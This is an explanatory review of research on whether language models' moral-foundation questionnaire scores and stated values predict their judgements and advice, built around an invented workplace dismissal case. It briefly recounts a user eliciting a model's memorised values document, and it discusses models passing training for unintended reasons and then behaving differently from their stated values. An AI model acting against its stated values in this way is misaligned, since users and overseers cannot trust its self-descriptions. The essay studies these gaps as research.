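# Whether language models' moral judgements and expressed empathy reflect their stated values

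## Stated values, moral judgement and empathy in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic, are two widely used examples. People consult them on moral and practical questions, and questions at work can be both, such as how to word a warning, whom to promote or whether to let somebody go. When asked what it values, such a model usually answers fluently and puts care and fairness near the top of the list. It is much less clear whether that answer predicts what the model will recommend when a manager describes a real problem. Psychologists have long studied the same question in people, and researchers now use their questionnaires to study it in models.

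### How a model comes to describe its values

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical settings, which the developer first tunes on a huge body of writing so that the model predicts the next token well. That writing includes sermons, staff handbooks, advice columns and many people's descriptions of themselves as compassionate. With this training alone, a model can continue a saint's speech or a bully's, depending on how the text begins.

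Developers then train the model to behave as an assistant. In training on human feedback, people compare several answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the kind of answer people preferred more likely. This works even if nobody writes down the values the model should have. If raters prefer warm replies to cold ones, the model becomes more likely to reply warmly, both about the user's troubles and about itself.

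In Anthropic's "Constitutional AI" method, as Fortune (2026) describes it, the model uses a document of written principles to critique and revise its own responses during training, so human ratings are no longer the only guide. The 2023 document was a list that borrowed from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Its successor, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), explains at length what Anthropic hopes Claude will be like, and why. Anthropic reports that Claude itself uses the document to construct training material: texts that help it learn what the document contains, conversations where the document might matter, responses that fit it, and rankings of possible responses. The texts should improve the model's account of its own values, while the responses and rankings should improve its conduct, but the two kinds of training may not succeed equally.

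*Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how, in late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its core values. The model had learned the document in training, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it there. It was not in the system prompt, the instructions that a company places before a conversation. So when a model describes itself as caring, it may do so because it has learned a text that describes it that way. The description could still be true, but it is poor evidence of how the model behaves.

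### Four things that pass for values

An invented case helps distinguish the different senses of "values". The manager of a small customer-service team must decide whether to dismiss an employee who has arrived late eleven times in two months. She is late because she looks after her sick father in the mornings until a carer comes, and colleagues take her calls when she is late. She does good work, and customers ask for her by name. The company's attendance rule permits dismissal after three written warnings, and she has had three.

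A stated value is a model's reply when someone asks, without describing a case, how much something such as compassion matters to it. A developer-stated value is one that a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI has published about how its model should behave. The company can hold that value sincerely even if the model falls short of it. A case answer is what the model recommends in a particular case, such as dismissal or a later start when a manager describes an employee's lateness. An action is what the model does, such as sending or not sending the dismissal letter when the manager has connected it to the personnel software. A value-action gap is a mismatch between the stated value and either the case answer or the action.

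Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals. OpenAI likewise acknowledges in its *Model Spec* (2025), the corresponding document for its models, that production models "do not yet fully reflect" it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons for this gap. The *Model Spec* may describe behaviour that models have not yet been trained for, since OpenAI usually writes it for a point up to three months away. Training can teach the wrong behaviour by accident. No training covers every situation. And a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations.

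The last of these is directly relevant to the lateness case, where the user is the manager and the employee takes no part in the conversation. A model that has learned to be considerate towards the user has not necessarily learned to give weight to an absent third party. Either habit would look like compassion in most of the exchanges that human raters see.

An apparent gap between a model's stated values and its behaviour can also have an innocent explanation. In one example in OpenAI's document, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer supplies the plan, while the disapproved one first demands an ethical justification. A model trained this way might simply write a dismissal letter when a manager asks for one. Leaving out the father would then reflect a different developer-stated value, respect for the user's choices, and would show little about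 what the model would recommend if the manager asked for advice on whether to dismiss the employee.

### Moral Foundations Theory

Many studies of models' values take their categories from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph put forward in 2004. In *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024) set out the theory's four basic claims: some moral foundations are innate, culture shapes them, people often reach moral judgements quickly and automatically, and morality consists of several concerns that can conflict. The theory describes how people make moral judgements, not how they should make them. It began with five foundations, and its proponents later suggested liberty as a sixth.

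| Foundation | What it concerns | Invented workplace breach |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Emotional and physical harm to others | A supervisor mocks a nervous trainee until he cries |
| Fairness | Equal treatment, and reward that matches contribution | A manager gives the team's bonus to a friend who did little of the work |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's own group against outsiders | A saleswoman ridicules her firm's product in front of a competitor |
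| Authority | Deference to legitimate authority and tradition | A clerk openly ignores a reasonable instruction from the head of department |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination | A cook clips his toenails in the staff kitchen |
| Liberty | Resistance to domination | A boss forbids his staff to meet one another outside work |

The fairness row combines two ideas. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) separates them into equality, meaning the same treatment and outcome for everyone, and proportionality, meaning reward according to merit or contribution. The two are separate scales, so a person can want hard workers to earn more and still want a more equal society.

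The theory does not justify applying any of this to a language model. Two of its four claims concern what people are born with and their rapid intuitions, and a model has no evolutionary history and no childhood. The model's answers may still fit neatly under the six headings, since people whose judgements do fit them wrote much of its training text. It remains to be checked whether the answers fit and whether sorting them this way predicts anything.

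### The questionnaire and the vignettes

Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008), in the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, measure the original five foundations with 30 scored items, six for each. For half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). For the other half they rate their agreement with a statement, again from 0 to 5. Two further items, one of them on whether being good at maths is morally relevant, only catch people who are not paying attention. Here is how one set of invented ratings becomes a care score:

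| Care item, in paraphrase | Rating |
|---|---|
| Relevance: whether someone suffered emotionally | 5 |
| Relevance: whether someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person | 4 |
| Relevance: whether someone was cruel | 5 |
| Agreement: compassion for the suffering is the most crucial virtue | 4 |
| Agreement: hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do | 4 |
| Agreement: killing a human being can never be right | 5 |

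The ratings sum to 5 + 4 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 27 out of 30, a mean of 4.5. That is high compared with politically moderate Americans, who average 20.2 on care, a mean of about 3.4. But a respondent who gives 5 to the first five items and 2 to the last, because she thinks killing is sometimes justified, also scores 27. Respondents with the same total can therefore disagree about a hard case.

The revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2 of Atari and colleagues, drops the relevance format and the fairness scale. It has 36 statements, six each for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them from 1 to 5, and the score is the average. A 4.5 on the old scale is not equivalent to a 4.5 on the new one, because the old scale starts at 0 and the new one at 1. Some of the new statements are about work, such as one that ties the size of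 a worker's raise to effort. Others ask about feelings, such as a care item on how much it pains respondents to see someone ignore another person's needs. A model's answer to that item is a statement about itself, which is the kind of output that training on feedback and principles shapes.

In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave the test to GPT-3 and PaLM, early models from OpenAI and Google. They entered each item as a separate prompt, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and repeated it 50 times. The prompt described the task, listed the permitted ratings and gave an example answer, whose rating they varied in case the model copied it. They then scored the majority answer to each item with the test's ordinary key. This gives one score per foundation but hides variation in the answers, since 26 fives and 24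 ones would count as a 5.

The Moral Foundations Vignettes ask respondents to judge conduct rather than principles. The full set has 132 one-sentence scenes, most of which describe somebody violating one foundation, and respondents rate how wrong the behaviour is on a five-point scale. One authority item, reproduced in *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, describes "an employee trying to undermine all of her boss' ideas in front of others". Averaging the ratings over several such scenes shows how harshly the respondent judges disrespect for authority.

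Judging a vignette is closer to answering a case than anything in the questionnaire is, but it still differs considerably. The designers tried to limit each vignette to a single moral foundation so that no other concern would count against the verdict, while the lateness case involves several competing concerns. Judging a vignette also means evaluating something a stranger has already done, whereas the manager has to choose what to do next.

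### Reliability, validity and empathy

A test is reliable to the extent that it gives the same result when only irrelevant details change. If a model's care score dropped from 27 to 19 because somebody reversed the order of the answer options, neither score could be trusted. Psychologists also check internal consistency, meaning whether the items of one scale rise and fall together across respondents. The conventional minimum is 0.70, and 1 is perfect. In a sample of 840 people from the United States and India, Atari and colleagues found 0.66 for the older questionnaire's care scale, 0.64 for fairness and 0.86 for purity. Care and fairness, the two scales that matter most for claims that models are kind and fair-minded, therefore fell below the minimum even in humans.

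Convergent validity is the extent to which a test agrees with other measures of the same or a closely related thing. Atari and colleagues report from earlier work that people's care scores on the older questionnaire correlate with empathy and generosity. Ideally, a model's results on the questionnaire and the vignettes would at least agree with each other. However, agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that has learned to present itself as caring could do so on both.

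Ecological validity is the extent to which a test score predicts behaviour in realistic tasks, and it matters most to people who want to rely on a model's advice. In *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, McCurrie, Crone and colleagues (2018) criticise moral psychology for relying almost entirely on text, which lacks the social and contextual cues of everyday encounters, and they assembled 69 videos of moral violations as a remedy. Their criticism applies less to chatbots, which normally work in text, but it still has some force because real messages can contain much more context than vignettes. A manager's message may run to several paragraphs and include a grudge, a deadline and a conspicuous omission, while a vignette has about fifteen words. A model could give identical vignette ratings every time (perfect reliability) and still give advice that the ratings don't predict.

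Empathy can be cognitive, affective or expressed. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person feels, as when a manager understands that an employee dreads walking past her colleagues' desks when she is late. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling, so that the manager feels some of that dread too. Expressed empathy is wording that shows understanding or concern, regardless of what produced it. "That sounds exhausting, and you have been carrying it alone" is expressed empathy whether it comes from a friend, a form letter or a language model.

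Readers can directly inspect only the wording of a reply. They can partly check cognitive empathy, because a reply can be right or wrong about what the employee feels. They cannot determine affective empathy from the text, even when the writer is human, since a manager who lies awake over the decision may send a curt email. A high care score does not establish affective empathy either, because it measures endorsement of a principle. Humans who endorse the principle also tend to have the feeling, but we cannot assume the same of a language model, which learned to produce such sentences differently.

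### What the scores would predict in the lateness case

A high care score may not predict whether a model will advise keeping the employee. Dismissal would add to the strain she is under, which is a reason to keep her, perhaps with a later start. But the colleagues who cover her calls are also under strain, and care extends to them. None of the six care items involves weighing one person's hardship against another's.

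A respondent with top marks for fairness on the older questionnaire could support either applying the rule or making an exception. If the company dismissed somebody else last year after three warnings, equality seems to require dismissing her too. Proportionality can support keeping her, because her good work has earned some patience, or dismissing her, because other people are doing part of her job.

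Valuing authority does not clearly predict enforcing the attendance rule, although enforcement may seem the obvious choice. The rule permits dismissal but does not require it, so deferring to the rule leaves the choice open, and deferring to the manager means backing whatever the manager already prefers. The MFQ-2 authority scale also includes obedience to parents and learning from elders, and a respondent who scores high on those items may well admire a daughter who puts her father first.

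Even if each score clearly favoured one decision, the scores would not show how the model weighs one value against another. A model that scores 27 on care and 27 on fairness has endorsed both strongly, but the totals don't show which it would put first when they conflict, or how many late mornings would change its judgement. Many good answers also recommend neither keeping nor dismissing the employee, such as advice to find out first whether the law protects carers or whether the carer could come earlier.

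A recommendation to dismiss the employee does not, on its own, establish a value-action gap. A fair test sets the prediction before the model answers, and the easiest prediction to defend is about how the answer will change when the case changes. A second version of the case could keep the eleven late arrivals, the good work and the three warnings, but replace the employee's sick father with late nights out. If a model with a high care score recommends dismissal in both versions and gives the father no weight in either its reasons or its proposed terms, that is some evidence of a gap. If it recommends dismissal only after weighing his illness against the load on her colleagues, it may have applied its stated value and still recommended the harsher outcome.

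## What models answer on moral questionnaires and standard vignettes

### The first profiles

Most later work on the moral profiles of language models builds on the 2023 study by Abdulhai and colleagues, who gave the older questionnaire to four versions of GPT-3 and to PaLM. They compared each model's five scores with the averages of liberals, moderates and conservatives in three human samples: 1,613 anonymous internet users, 7,226 American students and 478 South Korean students. They calculated the distance between a model and a human group by adding up the absolute differences between their scores on the five foundations.

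DaVinci2, the GPT-3 version that Abdulhai and colleagues studied most closely, scored highest on fairness and care and lowest on authority when given no special instructions, but its five scores were fairly close together. Conservatives tend to answer like that, whereas liberals put care and fairness well ahead of the rest. Of the human groups, DaVinci2 was closest to conservative internet users, at a distance of 1.23 points, compared with 4.03 for liberal ones. PaLM was closest to conservative South Koreans (0.90). DaVinci3, which OpenAI probably trained further on human feedback, was closest to moderate South Koreans (1.82). The researchers suggest that this extra training moves a model away from human opinion, but their figures are mixed, with DaVinci3 closer than DaVinci2 to five of the nine human groups.

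They also checked whether irrelevant text changed the scores by placing 50 random dialogues from books before the questionnaire. DaVinci2's fairness and loyalty scores hardly changed, while its care and authority scores changed more. PaLM's scores were steadier throughout.

Abdulhai and colleagues also tried to shift the scores with one-line instructions. "You are politically liberal" produced the emphasis on care and fairness that human liberals show. The conservative version lowered the fairness score, although human conservatives rate fairness highly, so DaVinci2 answered less like a conservative than it had with no instruction. They think the model may have learned a caricature of conservatism. Some instructions also affected a different score from the one they seemed to address. For example, telling the model that some people are more important than others, which seems to be about authority,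 gave the highest purity score of any prompt they tried.

### Care and fairness first

Newer models lean much further towards care and fairness. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, put each of the 30 scored items to 15 models ten times and averaged the ratings, which run from 0 to 5. These are the overall averages and four of the individual models:

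| Model | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 2.53 | 2.55 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.65 | 3.13 | 3.52 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.57 | 4.72 | 2.95 | 3.20 | 2.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

Care and fairness are the two highest-scoring foundations in 14 of the 15 models. The exception is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored lower on care than on purity. However, its standard errors look odd, at exactly zero on care and a full point on fairness, which could happen if only a handful of ratings were usable. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) later gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, seven psychological questionnaires in Chinese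 and English, with five runs in each language. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored relatively high on prosocial traits. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, fairness and care generally scored above the other three foundations.

The vignette results are similar at the top of the ranking. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 116 vignettes to 21 models from six companies. The models rated each one from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative American sample from a 2015 study. For most models, Kirgis averaged ten answers per vignette. For models whose developers disclose the probability of each answer, Kirgis instead averaged the three most likely ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

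The models roughly reproduced the human ranking of the foundations, but on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less severely. The gap was widest on loyalty, especially for OpenAI's models. In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis suspects such cases set loyalty against honesty, which developers train for directly, but did not test this.

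Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, likewise found loyalty at the bottom. They entered 90 vignettes into the public chat windows of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V-3, without a human sample for comparison. Unfairness drew an average rating of 2.86 and disloyalty 1.50. (Their discussion names liberty as the lowest, but in their results liberty sits significantly above loyalty.)

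Models usually rate purity as least important on the questionnaire, but on the vignettes they treat loyalty that way. Some models judge purity violations in the vignettes about as harshly as unfairness, with Mistral averaging 2.74 and 2.75. Differences between the items probably explain much of this. One purity item on the questionnaire is about the value of chastity, while one purity vignette has a man having sex with a frozen chicken before he cooks it. A model can give chastity a low rating and still condemn the man. A "purity score" from one test is a poor guide to the other. Kirgis notes that Nunes and colleagues gave models both tests and found significant inconsistencies between them.

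People, too, can score higher on care and fairness than on the other moral foundations. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) compared 1,282 Norwegians with six small models whose parameters are publicly available. Their version of the questionnaire scores each foundation from 6 to 36. The Norwegians averaged 26.7 on care and 27.0 on fairness, against 20.0 to 22.0 on the other three. Google's Gemma 4 also scored highest on care (33.0) and fairness (33.3), by a wider margin. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B departed from this pattern, scoring 26.7 on purity, far above the Norwegians' 20.0.

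The evidence conflicts on whether models' answers become more like people's as the models improve. Kirgis found that, for almost every company, larger and more capable models gave answers further from the human sample's than smaller and older ones did. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the answers of the two smallest versions of GPT-3 were generally further from people's than DaVinci2's were. Both findings could be right if weak models differ from people because their answers barely depend on the questions, while strong recent models differ because of how their developers trained them. Neither study tested that explanation.

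### Steady averages and unsteady answers

These profiles are all averages, which can be stable even when the individual answers vary. Suppose a model answers each of the six care items with a 3 half the time and a 5 half the time. A researcher who asks every item ten times gets 60 ratings with a mean of about 4. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1, so the standard error of the mean is 1/√60, or about 0.13. A second researcher who repeats the exercise will very probably report a care score between 3.75 and 4.25, and the two will agree that the model is stable. But the model never answers 4, and two managers who ask it the same item will get different answers half the time.

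Oliver and colleagues' results show the same thing in real data. They ran their 90 vignettes five times, in a different order each time, and computed two measures of agreement. The first, the intraclass correlation (ICC), measures how reliable the ratings from a single run are. The second, Cronbach's α, measures how reliable the average of all five runs is. With five runs, the two are linked by a simple formula:

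α = 5 × ICC / (1 + 4 × ICC)

For Gemini 2.0 Flash the ICC was 0.505, which gives an α of 0.84. The α alone would make the model look reliable, but a user sees only one run, which has a reliability of 0.505. On loyalty alone, Gemini's ICC was 0.05, so its ratings in one run barely predicted which loyalty violations it would rate as worse in the next. GPT-4, Claude and Grok 3 were much more consistent, with ICCs of 0.76 to 0.77 over all the vignettes. On average, ratings were most consistent for purity and least consistent for loyalty and authority.

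Even the better figures somewhat overstate consistency. The five runs took place within five hours, so they are no evidence about stability over months. Oliver and colleagues also began each run by telling the model that its responses should reflect consistent, learned patterns of moral reasoning, which encourages the consistency they were measuring.

Shao and colleagues, using five runs per language, likewise found high agreement between runs for most models. They trained classifiers to identify which of the nine models had produced a set of answers. The classifiers were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time when given the answers to all seven questionnaires, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Models evidently have recognisable answering habits. But the classifiers were still right 67 to 78 per cent of the time when given only the pattern of items a model had left unanswered, so a model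 can be recognisable without having distinctive values.

### Reversed scales, missing answers and a second language

Andersen and Dichas used a harder test of reliability than repeating a question word for word. For each item, they averaged the digits from 1 to 6, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. This removes the random variation between runs that comes from sampling answers. Then they reversed the scale, so that 1 meant strong agreement and 6 strong disagreement, and converted the results back to the original scale.

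Andersen and Dichas measured each profile's distance from the Norwegian average using squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to gaps in directions where people themselves vary a lot. Reversing the scale roughly halved the distance, from 5.42 to 2.80 for Gemma 4 and from 8.98 to 4.42 for Qwen3-14B. They say they cannot tell which of the two profiles is the "real" one, and report the midpoint.

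They also used the questionnaire's two control items. An attentive respondent rates one low and the other high. Of the Norwegians, 92.2 per cent passed, but three of the six models failed. A fourth, Qwen3-8B, had a 99 per cent chance of passing with the normal scale and 30 per cent with the reversed one, which suggests that its answers depended more on the digit's position than on its meaning.

The failed attention checks matter because a model can score close to human averages without responding to the content of the items. A respondent who gave 4 to every item without reading any would score 24 on each foundation, which is within one standard deviation of the Norwegian average on all five. Gemma 4, whose answers did follow the items, scored about six points too high on care and fairness, so on those two foundations it would seem less human than the respondent who read nothing. Without an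 attention check, a study that reports average distances from people cannot rule out that a close match came from answers that ignored the items.

Models do not give a valid rating for every item. Shao and colleagues gave a model each item up to five times and recorded a blank only if no attempt produced a valid rating. Even so, 15 per cent of the items on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire stayed blank, as did 27 per cent of its loyalty items. Across all seven questionnaires, the share of blanks ranged from 2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Shao and colleagues averaged the remaining ratings, so two models' loyalty scores may be based on different questions.

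The models tended to score higher on purity, loyalty and authority in Chinese than in English, and lower on fairness. When Shao and colleagues reworded the instructions but kept the response options, scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire changed more than scores on any of the other six instruments. However, they collected responses to the two versions about two months apart, so updates to the models could account for part of the change.

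### Playing a part

Developers and users often have models answer in character. Costa and colleagues measured how this affects the questionnaire scores. They gave each of their 15 models 100 persona prompts and asked each persona every item ten times, for a total of 30,000 requests per model. They computed two quantities from the ratings.

*Moral robustness* is about repetition. For persona p and question q, let σ(p,q) be the standard deviation of the ten ratings. Average it over all personas and questions to get σ̄. Robustness is then

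R = 1/σ̄

so a model whose repeated answers vary by 0.1 of a point on average has an R of 10. *Moral susceptibility* is about the difference that the persona makes. Let μ(p,q) be the mean of the ten ratings, and let τ(q) be the standard deviation of those means across the personas. Susceptibility is the average of τ(q) over the 30 questions:

S = (1/30) × Σ τ(q)

R, which measures how consistent a model's repeated answers are, and S, which measures how much the persona changes them, can vary independently. For example, if a model always answers 5 as a nurse and 2 as a drill sergeant, R is infinite because its answers never vary within a persona, but S is 1.5 because each answer is 1.5 points from their average of 3.5.

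| Model | R | Average variation on repetition (σ̄) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.009 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 12.9 | 0.078 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.100 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.306 | 0.70 |

Robustness, or how consistently a model repeats its ratings under the same persona, differed by a factor of 33 between the highest- and lowest-scoring models. Susceptibility, or how much its ratings shift between personas, differed by a factor of only 1.6. The two measures were almost uncorrelated across the 15 models (r = −0.03). Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never changed a rating when asked again under the same persona, yet its ratings shifted between personas about as much as other models' did. The models' average authority score was 4.58 under one persona and 1.64 under another.

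R, which Costa and colleagues call "moral robustness", measures only whether a model gives identical prompts identical ratings, so the name is too broad. A model could score high on R and still give a different profile if the researcher reverses the scale. They also set the temperature, which controls how often a model picks a less likely token, to 0.1, close to the minimum. Robustness falls quickly as the temperature rises, so these values do not carry over to products that run at a higher one.

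Their data also don't fully support their explanation of the results. They conclude that robustness comes mainly from post-training (the training as an assistant) because the developer accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale). But models from one developer usually share much else, including training data. They argue that susceptibility comes mainly from the earlier training on large bodies of text because it shows no clear dependence on the developer. Yet the developer accounts for 54 per cent of the variation in susceptibility in their sample, which is not statistically significant with 15 models but is hardly evidence that the developer makes no difference.

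Telling a model to answer as someone else can change its scores without making them accurate. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) told six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to answer the MFQ-2 as people from 19 countries. He took 50 samples for each combination of model and country and compared the results with human answers from the same places. The match was worst for Japan. Münker concludes that the models understate moral differences between cultures and represent Western countries better, and that larger models are not consistently more accurate.

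Seven of the published distances exceed 4, which is impossible if they are, as Münker describes them, mean absolute differences on a scale from 1 to 5. The claim of flattening is also too broad. Münker tested whether the country in the prompt made a statistically significant difference to the answers on each item. It did on only 2 of the 36 items for Mistral 7B, which fits the claim, but on 32 for the larger Mistral and 34 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The latter two models answered differently for different countries, though their answers could still be wrong about the people who live there.

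Andersen and Dichas had more success with a single country. They told the models to answer as an adult Norwegian in a survey panel and mentioned the welfare state, without naming any foundation. Gemma 4's distance from the real Norwegians fell from 3.65 to 2.05. However, at least one model did not answer attentively until it was given the persona, so part of the apparent change in values may be a change from ignoring the questions to answering them.

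### What the scores measure

Adding six ratings into a care score assumes that the six items measure one thing. Checking their internal consistency takes many respondents, and a single model counts as only one. Andersen and Dichas asked each item in a fresh conversation, so they could not tell how a single model's answers vary together. Kirgis instead examined how scores vary across models. Loyalty, authority and purity were correlated, as they are in people. Care and fairness, which correlate at 0.61 among the Norwegians, were not strongly correlated, but care was correlated with purity and authority. Kirgis guesses that this is because developers train models hard against anything toxic. If so, a high care score may partly measure a general tendency to condemn offensive behaviour, which the profile alone cannot separate from concern for the person who gets hurt.

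A moral profile also doesn't show how a model behaves. Abdulhai and colleagues partly addressed this by putting DaVinci2 through a dialogue in which somebody asks for a donation to Save the Children, 20 times for each of the instructions they had used to shift its scores. The average donation was $93 with no instruction, $145 with the instruction that maximised its loyalty score ("You would sacrifice yourself for your country") and $88 with the one that maximised its care score ("You do not like to cause harm"). The donations varied too much to conclude that the care instruction reduced giving, but it did not produce the generosity towards children that a high care score might suggest. The instruction to be conservative cut the average to $24, even though the loyalty and authority instructions, which express values that conservatives tend to stress, had raised it.

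Abdulhai and colleagues take these differences as a sign that questionnaire scores are related to behaviour. A simpler reading is that each instruction changed both the scores and the behaviour. A model prompted with the statement that it would sacrifice itself for its country may offer more money because of that statement, whatever its loyalty score. To test whether the score itself predicts anything, a researcher would have to compare models whose scores differ without such instructions and see whether their answers on cases differ accordingly.

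## Whether moral-foundation scores predict advice on cases

Two studies tested whether models' moral-foundation scores were linked to their answers about specific cases, without using instructions to shift either. One compared questionnaire scores with vignette ratings over many runs of the same model, and the other compared the scores with advice across 16 models.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, gave four models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and 68 of the vignettes. They dropped Llama 2 because its answers were too wordy for the set-up, and Gemini Pro because it hardly ever returned the right number of ratings. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 each completed 200 runs, taking both tests in one conversation, with the questionnaire first in half the runs and the vignettes first in the other half. After excluding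 malformed answers and failed attention checks, the researchers had 182 usable runs from GPT-4 and 158 from Claude 2.1.

"Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?" calls answers hypocritical if they endorse a value in the abstract but conflict with it on a concrete case. Its example is a person who rates unfairness as highly relevant to right and wrong but sees nothing wrong with a student copying a classmate's exam answers.

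To measure this, Nunes and colleagues treated each run as if it were one human respondent. For each type of vignette they fitted a linear regression:

average wrongness rating = b₀ + b₁ × care + b₂ × fairness + b₃ × loyalty + b₄ × authority + b₅ × purity

The predictors are each run's five questionnaire scores, and R² is the share of the variation in ratings between runs that they account for. In an earlier study of Americans, R² ranged from 0.17 to 0.38, and the matching score always helped predict the ratings. For example, people who scored high on care judged cruelty more harshly.

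The models' foundation scores, by contrast, explained little of the variation in their vignette ratings. R² stayed below 0.08 except for Claude's loyalty and liberty ratings, where it was about 0.10. Neither model's care, fairness or authority score predicted its ratings of the matching vignettes, though GPT-4's loyalty score did predict its loyalty ratings. Claude's purity score predicted its ratings for every foundation, which looks more like general severity than a concern for purity. Nunes and colleagues concluded that both models were hypocrites and that the results fit mimicry better than a grasp of moral concepts.

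Measurement noise alone doesn't explain an R² below 0.10. Noise limits how strongly two tests can correlate, even if they measure the same thing. The ceiling on their correlation is √(α₁ × α₂), where each α is the internal consistency of one test. Claude's α averaged 0.46 on the questionnaire and 0.91 on the vignettes, so the ceiling is √(0.46 × 0.91) ≈ 0.65, or an R² of 0.42. GPT-4's values were 0.81 and 0.72, which give a ceiling of about 0.76, or an R² of 0.58.

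The more serious problem is that the study compares a hundred people with a hundred runs of GPT-4. The correlation among people exists because their values differ, but every run uses the same model. Suppose a model had perfectly fixed values, scoring about 4.5 on care in every run and rating every act of cruelty close to the top of the scale. The small differences between its runs would be sampling noise, unrelated across the two tests, so R² would be near zero. By this method the model would count as a hypocrite, even though its judgements matched its stated values. A model that scored 4.5 on care but found nothing wrong with any cruelty would get the same R², although only this second model is a hypocrite by the researchers' own definition.

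However, Claude's α of 0.91 on the vignettes means that its runs did differ systematically, with some harsher than others across the board. If values caused that harshness, it should also have appeared on the questionnaire, especially as the first test's answers were still in the conversation when the model took the second. But a model that writes 68 ratings in a single list can continue the pattern of its first few numbers, which raises α whether or not any value lies behind it. So the study shows that a run's drift towards harshness or leniency on one test didn't carry over to the other, which is a much smaller finding than hypocrisy.

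*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists "moral hypocrisy" among the signs that models represent morality in brittle ways. *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, a review of the field by Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), cites the same work for the more modest point that results on moral tests need not imply stable moral beliefs. That point holds despite the objection about repeated runs, but given that objection, I think these data do not support the "moral hypocrisy" label.

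### Seventeen models as seventeen respondents

One remedy is to compare different models, which can in principle have different values. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17: four from Google's Gemma 3 family, two versions of Gemini 2.5, three Llama models, two from Mistral, five from Qwen, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychological experiments. None came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Besides the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the models took the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (22 statements about women and men) and the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale (eight questions about Black people in society). Each model received one item at a time and completed all three questionnaires five times.

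Before asking whether the scores predicted anything, Jung and colleagues checked whether they were stable. They reworded every item while keeping its meaning, reversed the order of the answer options, and replaced the colon in "Your answer:" with a question mark. For each change they counted the fraction of answers that stayed exactly the same. These are the results for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire:

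| Change | Least consistent model | Most consistent model | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | 0.41 (Gemma 3 12B) | 0.85 (Centaur) | 0.62 |
| Reversed answer options | 0.40 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.72 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 0.62 |
| Question mark for colon | 0.61 (Gemma 3 1B) | 0.97 (three models) | 0.67 |

The measure is strict in one way, since it counts a move from 4 to 5 the same as a move from 0 to 5. But the standard for consistency under rewording was lenient. The researchers had 144 Americans answer both wordings and accepted any model that would not be an outlier in consistency among those people. Gemma 3 12B changed 59 per cent of its answers on the moral questionnaire and still passed.

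Reversing the options changed the models' answers most, as it did in the Norwegian study. But part of that effect is ordinary variation between runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed a third of its answers when only the punctuation changed, almost as many as when the scale was reversed. Llama 3.1 8B depends more clearly on the order, since it kept 88 per cent of its answers under the new punctuation and 40 per cent under the reversed scale. On the racism scale, Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers when the options were reversed, so its score there can hardly reflect the content of the questions.

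Jung and colleagues rate reliability as moderate overall. They then tested convergent validity using three relationships that psychologists had found in people. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two tests rank the models. It is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

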